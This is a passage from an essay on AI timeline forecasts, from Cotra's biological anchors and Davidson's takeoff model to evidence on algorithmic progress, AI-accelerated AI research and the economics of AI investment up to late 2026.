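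Her method has two parts. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a project could afford that much. For the first part, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide to training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
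| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
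| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, this is clear almost at once, while learning to run a company might take years of experience for each lesson. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report, and it changes the estimates in the table by a factor of 100,000. The lifetime anchor also depends heavily on judgement. Cotra's median is ten thousand times the 10²⁴ FLOP given earlier for a brain's first thirty years, partly because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied that existing systems might already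 be transformative.

For the second part, she extended three trends. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. As *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes, she also assumed that the largest project would spend $1 billion on training in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

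A rough calculation shows how these give a date. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. By 2050, twelve halvings of the price raise this to 4 × 10²⁰, and twelve doublings in efficiency mean that each operation does as much as about 4,000 did in 2020. If 1% of the largest economy is then $400 billion, a project with that budget can buy the equivalent of 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That is more than the medians of four of the six anchors, which together have 60% of the weight. Cotra's full calculation, which gives each anchor a wide spread and limits some of the trends, put the chance at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports medians of 2090 for her conservative version and 2040 for her aggressive one.

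This forecast has almost no lag between hardware and software. Cotra thought it plausible that once a project could afford the training run, somebody would build the system, by that route or a cheaper one. Economic incentives enter the forecast through the spending trend, which she assumed rather than derived from wages.

### Yudkowsky's attack and the replies

Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He thought the whole approach repeated Moravec's error. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing it takes at a given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to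 think that AI will need as many operations as a brain, because it will use them in a completely different way.

Yudkowsky also thought the estimate was bound to be too high, because researchers "are economic agents" who look for methods that need less computation, and they keep finding them. Around 2006, someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AI was far away. Learning by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces error, then turned out to need far less computation than evolution. Yudkowsky expected more changes of this kind well before 2050.

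Cotra meant her allowance for better algorithms to cover this, but he did not think a steady rate could. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years, it falls about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using the methods of 2006 and fifty times its computing power. He found this absurd, since the networks of 2006 stopped improving when people made them bigger. This seems to me his best objection, because an average rate of improvement is a poor guide to methods that cannot use more computing power.

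Yudkowsky was less persuasive when he mocked Cotra's date. He cited "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra had. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) said that past forecasts do not follow the law closely. He added that if AI arrives around the middle of the century, or sooner, as Yudkowsky expected, then "a few decades" has been a good answer for several decades.

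Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, also thought Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. Karnofsky treated Cotra's date as a soft upper limit, because if a brute-force method would work by 2050, a cleverer one could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had already doubted that the brute-force method would work, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT's design probably would work, given decades of further innovation, and he doubted that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040.

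### Cotra's revisions and Davidson's model

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had previously imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Her main reason for the change, given in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that she now thought a system that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining abilities. Researchers get quick feedback on much of this work, so the shorter horizons in her table became more plausible. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

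But she had expected companies to make more commercial use of language models by then, a few months before ChatGPT was released. This shortfall suggests that sales of AI labour had still done little to pay for the training runs of 2022.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, put the economic feedback into the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Cotra's trends in spending and research simply continued. In Davidson's model they respond to what AI can do:

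1. Larger training runs and better algorithms let AI do a growing share of the economy's mental work.
2. Once that share is large enough to impress investors, spending on training runs, chips and research grows faster.
3. AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up both.
4. Faster progress leads to more automation, and the cycle repeats.

If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project at negligible cost, and people shift to the other half, the project can run up to twice as fast. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, it can run up to ten times as fast. The remaining tasks limit the project's speed until AI can do them too, and Davidson allowed for such bottlenecks.

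His best guess was that AI able to do all mental work would need about 10,000 times as much effective training compute as AI able to do a fifth of it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation. If it grew 3.6 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years. With the feedback, his median estimate was about three years.

Davidson's model is the clearest version of the incentive premise in this literature, because investors pay for each stage after seeing the last one earn money, as Bostrom and Moravec had both hoped, rather than paying for a complete artificial human on faith. But the model assumes that more training compute eventually produces human-level AI, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. It also assumes that partly automated work is worth a lot, which was not true on the cotton farms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports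 that Davidson's changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than Cotra did in 2020, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten describes a comparison by John Crox, who checked Davidson's assumptions against figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computing. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. Cotra had based her estimate largely on a single study of image recognition and had written that she spent the least time on this part. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

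The difference between these growth rates moves the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 10²³ FLOP, and a typical requirement in these models is around 10³⁵, a trillion times as much. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would take less than 12 years and reach it in 2032. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

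Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and that Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was a weak point. But he had expected new kinds of AI to overturn the calculation, and so far the faster progress has come from deep learning. Larger successors to GPT-3 did not level off soon after its release. He did mention one deep learning technique that might speed up progress, "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network to process each token. He doubted it would succeed, but it became standard. Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as a soft upper limit looks good, although his own median of about 2060 looks too late.

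None of this proves that the anchors themselves were right. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the sensible average may have been luck. Cotra's original forecast also has not failed, since she gave transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving by 2030.

Cotra has kept revising her views, nearly always towards earlier dates. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI companies would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She also expected that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain.

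In November, METR, the research organisation where Cotra now works, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

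This is the third step of Davidson's cycle, and it has come sooner than he expected. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called the study a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research earlier. He also thought it ruled out the view that extra research labour would help little because of a shortage of computers for experiments. He still thought it plausible that such a shortage would slow progress later, and that some better algorithms can only be found by training larger models.

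## How much software progress depends on computing power, 2013 to 2026

Davidson's last point matters for the hardware argument. If researchers can find some algorithms only by training larger models, cheaper computers will bring better software, whatever happens to wages. But brain-scale computers could exist for decades without suitable software if algorithms improve independently of computing power.

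### Six fields and a coincidence

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records of progress in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to this progress as better hardware did. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades (a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%). Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Hardware seemed to account for about half the progress in each game, though the chess estimates were very noisy.

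The pattern was less clear in other fields. Over two decades, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose ten-thousandfold. Katja Grace could not tell how much of that gain came from hardware. Some programs for planning problems roughly doubled in speed every year on the same machines. In contests to solve logical formulas, programs got only 5% to 15% faster a year.

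Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, so her overall figure probably overstates the progress of algorithms in general. This bias can be large. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress than the logic contests did.

Hanson, who saw her findings before publication, thought it odd that the two rates were so similar, because huge companies with large research departments make hardware, while many small groups who copy one another make algorithms. He suggested that hardware gains drive both rates. Faster computers let researchers try more ideas, some of which turn out to be better. Researchers may also know of algorithms that help only on big problems. If an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes 1,000*n*, the new one is ten times slower for 100 items and a hundred times faster for 100,000.

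If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms that split work among processors should keep improving while progress on others slows. This is because gains in the speed of single processors had slowed by then, while machines with many processors were still speeding up as quickly as before. The later success of neural networks on graphics processors fits this prediction, though it is only one case. His explanation would also mean that money spent on hardware research helps software more than it appears to.

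### New chess programs on old computers

Chess can help separate software progress from hardware progress, because a new program can be run at the speed of an old computer. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke limited how many positions the program Stockfish 8 could examine. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, then worked out which computers could have examined that many positions. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. Deep Blue had used 480 special chess chips to beat him.

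A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he used records of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on actual old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Desktop programs did not play that well until about 2006, so the hardware was good enough about nine years before the software arrived. The exact gap is uncertain. Stockfish may have had more memory than an old computer would have offered, but a version adapted to old processors might have done better.

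In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed tests of whether newer chess programs are better in general or just better suited to big computers. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older program needed about 32 times as much computing to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, so software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

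Over a longer period, software's share of the progress looks larger. Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the mid-1990s, drew 18 and won none of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 when both ran on the same modern computers. Rebel on a 1994 computer was 1,215 Elo points weaker than Stockfish on a 2020 one, and moving Rebel to modern hardware closed only 274 points of that gap.

Even so, some of the newer programs' advantage depends on more powerful computers. Stockfish's lead shrank on the oldest and slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to play at the same level on a 1990s processor, although neural-network programs can beat programs like Stockfish on modern hardware.

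Programmers in 1997 could have run Stockfish, but they would have struggled to develop it. Its developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games. A good desktop processor of 2021 examined about 71 million positions a second, and a 1995 Pentium about 6,200. A batch of games that takes an hour on the newer machine would take about 16 months on the older one. Programmers could have used shallower searches or more computers, but they would still have learned much more slowly which changes worked.

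### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images were no longer available, so he made a substitute set from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper.

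He then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989:

1. A different measure of error and a newer rule for adjusting the parameters cut the mistakes to 72.
2. Training on slightly shifted copies of the images cut them to 43.
3. Switching off random parts of the network during training, along with a simpler formula for each artificial neuron, cut them to 32.

The improved network took almost four times as long to train, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989, but it was no slower to use. Researchers could therefore have cut errors by about 60% on the computers they already had. Training on seven times as many images reduced the errors further, to 24. Karpathy thought further large improvements would need a bigger network and more computing power. He could not have used many of the other inventions made since 1989, because they mainly help large networks.

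Karpathy also knew which methods to try. Thirty 12-day attempts would have taken a year on the old workstation, but about three hours on his laptop. As in chess, old hardware could run much better software than it had, but finding that software on it would have been slow.

### Measuring progress in language models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in machine learning by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who defined algorithmic efficiency this way, found in 2020 that training a model to match AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012.

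In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation a language model needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They collected results for hundreds of models, rather than retraining old ones, and fitted formulas relating each model's loss to its size, training data and date. Their main formula assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation on a small training run as on a large one. They also tried formulas without this assumption and concluded that the difference was negligible.

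Newer models were also larger, so it is hard to tell from published results how much of the improvement came from new ideas. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimate about tenfold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They removed one improvement at a time from small transformers and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even including published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

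Much of the missing gain appeared in a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an earlier kind of language network. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models and several hundred times at the scale of 2023's. With the other improvements included, the total gain was 3,360-fold for a large training run in 2023, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hardware that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in a decade, so on small runs algorithms may have improved more slowly than hardware.

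A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this ties software to hardware. Suppose a new method performs as well on a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP as the old method would with ten times as much computation, and as well on a run of 10²³ FLOP as the old method would with a hundred times as much.

1. A laboratory that can afford 10¹⁹ FLOP adopts the new method. It gets the result the old method would have given with 10²⁰.
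2. The laboratory's computers then improve until it can afford 10²³ FLOP. Nobody has any new ideas in the meantime. It now gets what the old method would have given with 10²⁵.
3. Measured against the old method, its training runs have become 100,000 times more effective. Computers account for a factor of 10,000. The usual accounting credits the other factor of ten to algorithmic progress, although all of it came from using the same method on a larger machine.
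4. If the laboratory had stayed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, it would have had none of this second gain. It might not even have realised how good the method was.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the models they tested. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs perform at larger sizes, which few people have studied. But they measured a growing gap directly within the range they tested. This is good evidence that forecasters should not project algorithmic progress and computing power as separate trends. If training budgets stop growing, some of the algorithmic progress that brought forward Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts should slow too.

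Researchers might adapt to having less computing power, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that laboratories may have found methods suited to large machines because they expected to have them. This resembles Hicks's idea that expensive labour leads people to invent ways to use less of it. Scarce computing would give researchers more reason to look for methods that work well on small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

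Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the current rate of software progress that range from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to ten times a year when the estimate includes every stage of training. Over five years, the lower rate gives less than an eightfold gain and the higher one a gain of 100,000 times. Some of the improvement may come from better data, which can be expensive to make and does not automatically get cheaper when hardware does.

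### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If better software requires large experiments, hiring more researchers will not help much once they run short of computers. How much extra researchers help depends on the σ introduced earlier, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory minimizing its costs will increase its computing per researcher by σ%.

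A standard formula for research output is

*F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

where *K* is computing for experiments and *L* is research labour. Suppose both start at 1, and the laboratory then adds researchers without adding computers:

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | just under 2 |

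If a laboratory had a million times as many researchers but the same computers, its output would rise enormously with the high value but not quite double with the low value.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that computing and researchers are good substitutes.

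They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment becomes ten times as expensive. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that extra researchers could not replace them. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

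Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption looks doubtful because Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. But the comparison does show that the dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson, in their paper for Forethought, thought researchers could work around a shortage of computing. The evidence on transformers and LSTMs gives reason to doubt this, because small experiments greatly understated the advantage of transformers.

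In September 2026, it was still unclear how much software progress depends on computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but says nobody knows whether they have to.

Whether thought can replace experiments is easier to study when an AI model does the research, because an experimenter can vary the amount of thinking and the amount of computing separately. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.0 planned AI experiments. The model used computing more efficiently when it thought for longer. The last step, from its usual maximum effort to an even more thorough set-up, made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with computing and raised the total cost by 53%.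 The uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.86 to 2.18, so the last step may not have helped. The overall pattern is still some evidence that thought can replace experiments.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the opposite change by giving OpenAI's Codex much faster chips for its research projects. An automated reviewer gave the resulting papers an average score of 4.26, compared with 4.51 on the slower chips. The faster chips did not help because Codex was designing poor experiments. Computing power may still matter for researchers who design good ones.

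### AI that does AI research

Until recently, a laboratory had to buy computers and hire researchers separately. Once AI can do research, a laboratory can add research labour by running more copies of the AI on its computers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

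Cunningham and colleagues also collected Anthropic's reports of what its AI was contributing. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues thought this was probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times.

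Better AI helps researchers make better AI, but this does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when it would do so without any more people or computers. Three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

*return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1*

1. **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both had been roughly tripling each year, so they set it at 1.
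2. **Effect of algorithms on AI.** They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5 for the formula.
3. **Effect of AI on research.** This has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research output by about 15%.

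Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research productivity had quadrupled over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold increase. Each point's contribution is probably rising, though, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

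Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that running more copies of an AI is not enough. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could replace him. AI therefore has to take over more kinds of research task and also do each task with less computation. If it only takes over more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same computers across all of them, while efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks humans still do.

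Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as continued acceleration requires, but that the computation needed to run it is falling only just fast enough. The computation needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while laboratories' staffs have been growing about 2.4-fold. Comparing these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required 1. Earlier estimates of similar returns range from 0.83 for chess to 1.89 for language models, and Forethought's researchers put them anywhere between 0.4 and 4.

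Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If σ (see the table above) is low, progress could stall even when both conditions hold.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. METR tested agents on making a small language model train faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's contributions cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models may do better. Still, AI could become very good at research with quick, clear tests and improve much less at jobs where it takes months to find out whether a decision was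 right. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would produce better software, but not necessarily human-level AI.

AI systems working as researchers could shorten the serial bottleneck if they improve how research is done as well as adding labour. In the earlier hypothetical model, experiments took at least five years regardless of the number of researchers. If AI systems chose experiments well enough to halve the testing time per discovery, that minimum would fall to two and a half years.

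The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled, which suggests that something like this may be happening. This doubling is the main evidence behind the November forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers, so the doubling does not prove that the process can sustain itself, but it does make it less likely that most of the time between discoveries was unavoidable waiting.

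## Investment in AI that does paid work, 2023 to 2026

The computers behind this progress are expensive. By late April 2026, large technology companies had announced $740 billion of capital spending for the year, 69% more than in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* (Rogelberg, 2026). If the incentive premise is right, companies are spending much of this money in the hope of selling a substitute for paid labour. But investors could also profit from consumer subscriptions, advertising, or tools that help people do their existing jobs.

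### What the companies say they want

Mechanize, a start-up that three former Epoch AI researchers founded in 2025, is the most open about replacing workers. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise office tasks, and says it aims to fully automate the economy. At its launch, it justified this aim by citing the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. This argument is almost identical to the incentive premise, but Mechanize is a small supplier and accounts for very little of the spending.

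OpenAI's 2018 charter also measures success against paid work, but the company has emphasized this less in recent statements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described them as a shift in focus from future AI to the present. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the human role becomes more important as AI improves, and that people will remain responsible for "deciding what is worth doing".

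In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic would tell investors its potential market was more than $30 trillion a year. Companies usually base such a figure on what customers already spend on similar products, but Anthropic started from all the work that AI models could do, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. Alex Brunicki, an investor she interviewed, said that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

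SpaceX had made a similar claim before listing its shares in June. It put its market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, thought the AI figure was already at the limit of what was plausible. By comparison, all 191 technology companies in a broad American share index had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before.

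Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is unrelated to wages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals. On this reading, Anthropic's top priority is to automate its own researchers' work.

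These statements are weak evidence about motives, because each company was addressing a particular audience. Companies have reason to describe an enormous market when they are selling shares, and to stress how much people will still matter when they are worried about public anger. But many investors heard a pitch based on the value of human work and funded the companies.

### What customers buy

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Parekh credits most of this growth to Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and Claude Cowork, which does other office tasks.

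Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers spending more than $100,000 provided 74% of it, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

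OpenAI's ChatGPT has a much larger consumer audience than Anthropic's Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 5.4% for Claude. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. This part of the market is closer to search engines than to hired labour, and a company could make large profits from it without replacing any workers.

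Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that 77% of business use through its programming interface involved handing over a task rather than working through it with the model, compared with about half of use on its chat service. Handing over a task is still far from replacing an employee, because a job usually consists of many tasks, and the employee may spend the time saved on the others.

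However, an employer can value AI in terms of wages without dismissing anyone. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and a tool lets that engineer produce 25% more. If the extra work is worth as much as the rest, the employer should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for the tool. Four engineers could then do the work of five, or the employer could keep all five and get more done, and the seller would earn the same per engineer either way.

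The incentive premise therefore does not depend on today's customers replacing people. A tool that earns $50,000 by helping an engineer gives its maker a reason to build a somewhat better one, but human-level AI is worth the extra cost only if the later improvements also pay. So far they have. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly fifteen times its level a year earlier, and over that year its models became able to do longer tasks with less help.

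### The size of the prize

The revenue from selling artificial labour depends on four quantities:

*revenue = wages × share of work AI does × price as a share of the wage × share of the price that reaches AI developers*

AI has to be priced below the wage of the worker it replaces because customers want a discount, particularly if they have to reorganise their business to use it. Some of what they pay goes to firms that build products on the models or resell them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

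The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 154 million jobs in May 2024, with average annual pay of $67,920, for a total of $10.5 trillion. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers around the world, including the self-employed, received 52.4% of global income in 2024. That share is about $63 trillion, using Nolan's figure of $120 trillion for the world economy. Anthropic's $30 trillion is almost half of that.

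The other three quantities are guesses, so the table uses a low and a high value for each.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work that AI does | 5% | 50% |
| Price as a share of the wage | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the price that reaches AI developers | 25% | 75% |
| **Developers' revenue as a share of wages** | **0.25%** | **19%** |
| Yearly revenue from US wages | $26 billion | $2 trillion |
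| Yearly revenue from world labour income | $160 billion | $12 trillion |

The high case is 75 times the low one, so investors who accept the basic idea can still defend a very wide range of spending. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimate in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI was about $100 billion in July 2026. That is about 0.16% of world labour income, which is below the low case even if we count every consumer subscription as replaced labour.

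The $740 billion of capital spending needs a much larger market. Suppose AI does a tenth of the world's paid work at a quarter of the wage, and half of the price reaches the companies paying for the computers. Their revenue is then about $790 billion a year, which would just cover spending at the 2026 rate and leave little for electricity and staff. If they could sell only in the United States on the same terms, AI would have to do more than half of all paid work there. (Some of the computers also run advertising and ordinary business software, so artificial labour doesn't have to pay for all of them.)

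Anthropic has made a similar bet, having agreed by October 2026 to buy about $800 billion of computing. Spread over five years, that would be $160 billion a year, more than twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Next Web reports that Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which would cover that yearly bill but is less than 1% of its claimed market.

Based on the table, several companies could each earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a modest share of the world's paid work. This suggests that Gruber (2026) overstates the case in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* by arguing that such a large valuation makes sense only if Anthropic alone wins a race to superintelligence. Competition could still hold profits down, though, since Nordhaus found that innovators usually keep only a small part of the gains.

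Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much it would make sense to invest if AI could eventually do everything. The model works in four steps:

1. Investors buy chips and pay for research, which together increase the effective compute available for training.
2. More training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, until it can do all of them.
3. Chips running the trained AI add to the supply of labour, so the economy produces more.
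4. Investors decide how much of the extra output to put back into chips and research, knowing what it will achieve.

Under the model's standard settings, the optimal choice is to invest roughly $25 trillion almost immediately, more than thirty times the capital spending announced for 2026. This result depends on how much full automation is worth and how certain the model's investors are of achieving it. If full automation adds $30 trillion a year, a $25 trillion investment pays for itself in ten months. If investors see only a one-in-twenty chance that it works, the expected gain falls to $1.5 trillion a year, and the same investment takes almost 17 years to pay for itself.

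Real investors are much less certain than the investors in GATE. Like Davidson's model, GATE assumes that enough training produces AI that can do all work.

Investors have so far waited for evidence, as Moravec expected. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware that matches it became cheaper than a $25-an-hour worker between 2015 and 2017, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and raised most of its money after its products were selling. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion, $111 billion of it in the previous six months, and it still had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

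### How much paid work AI can do

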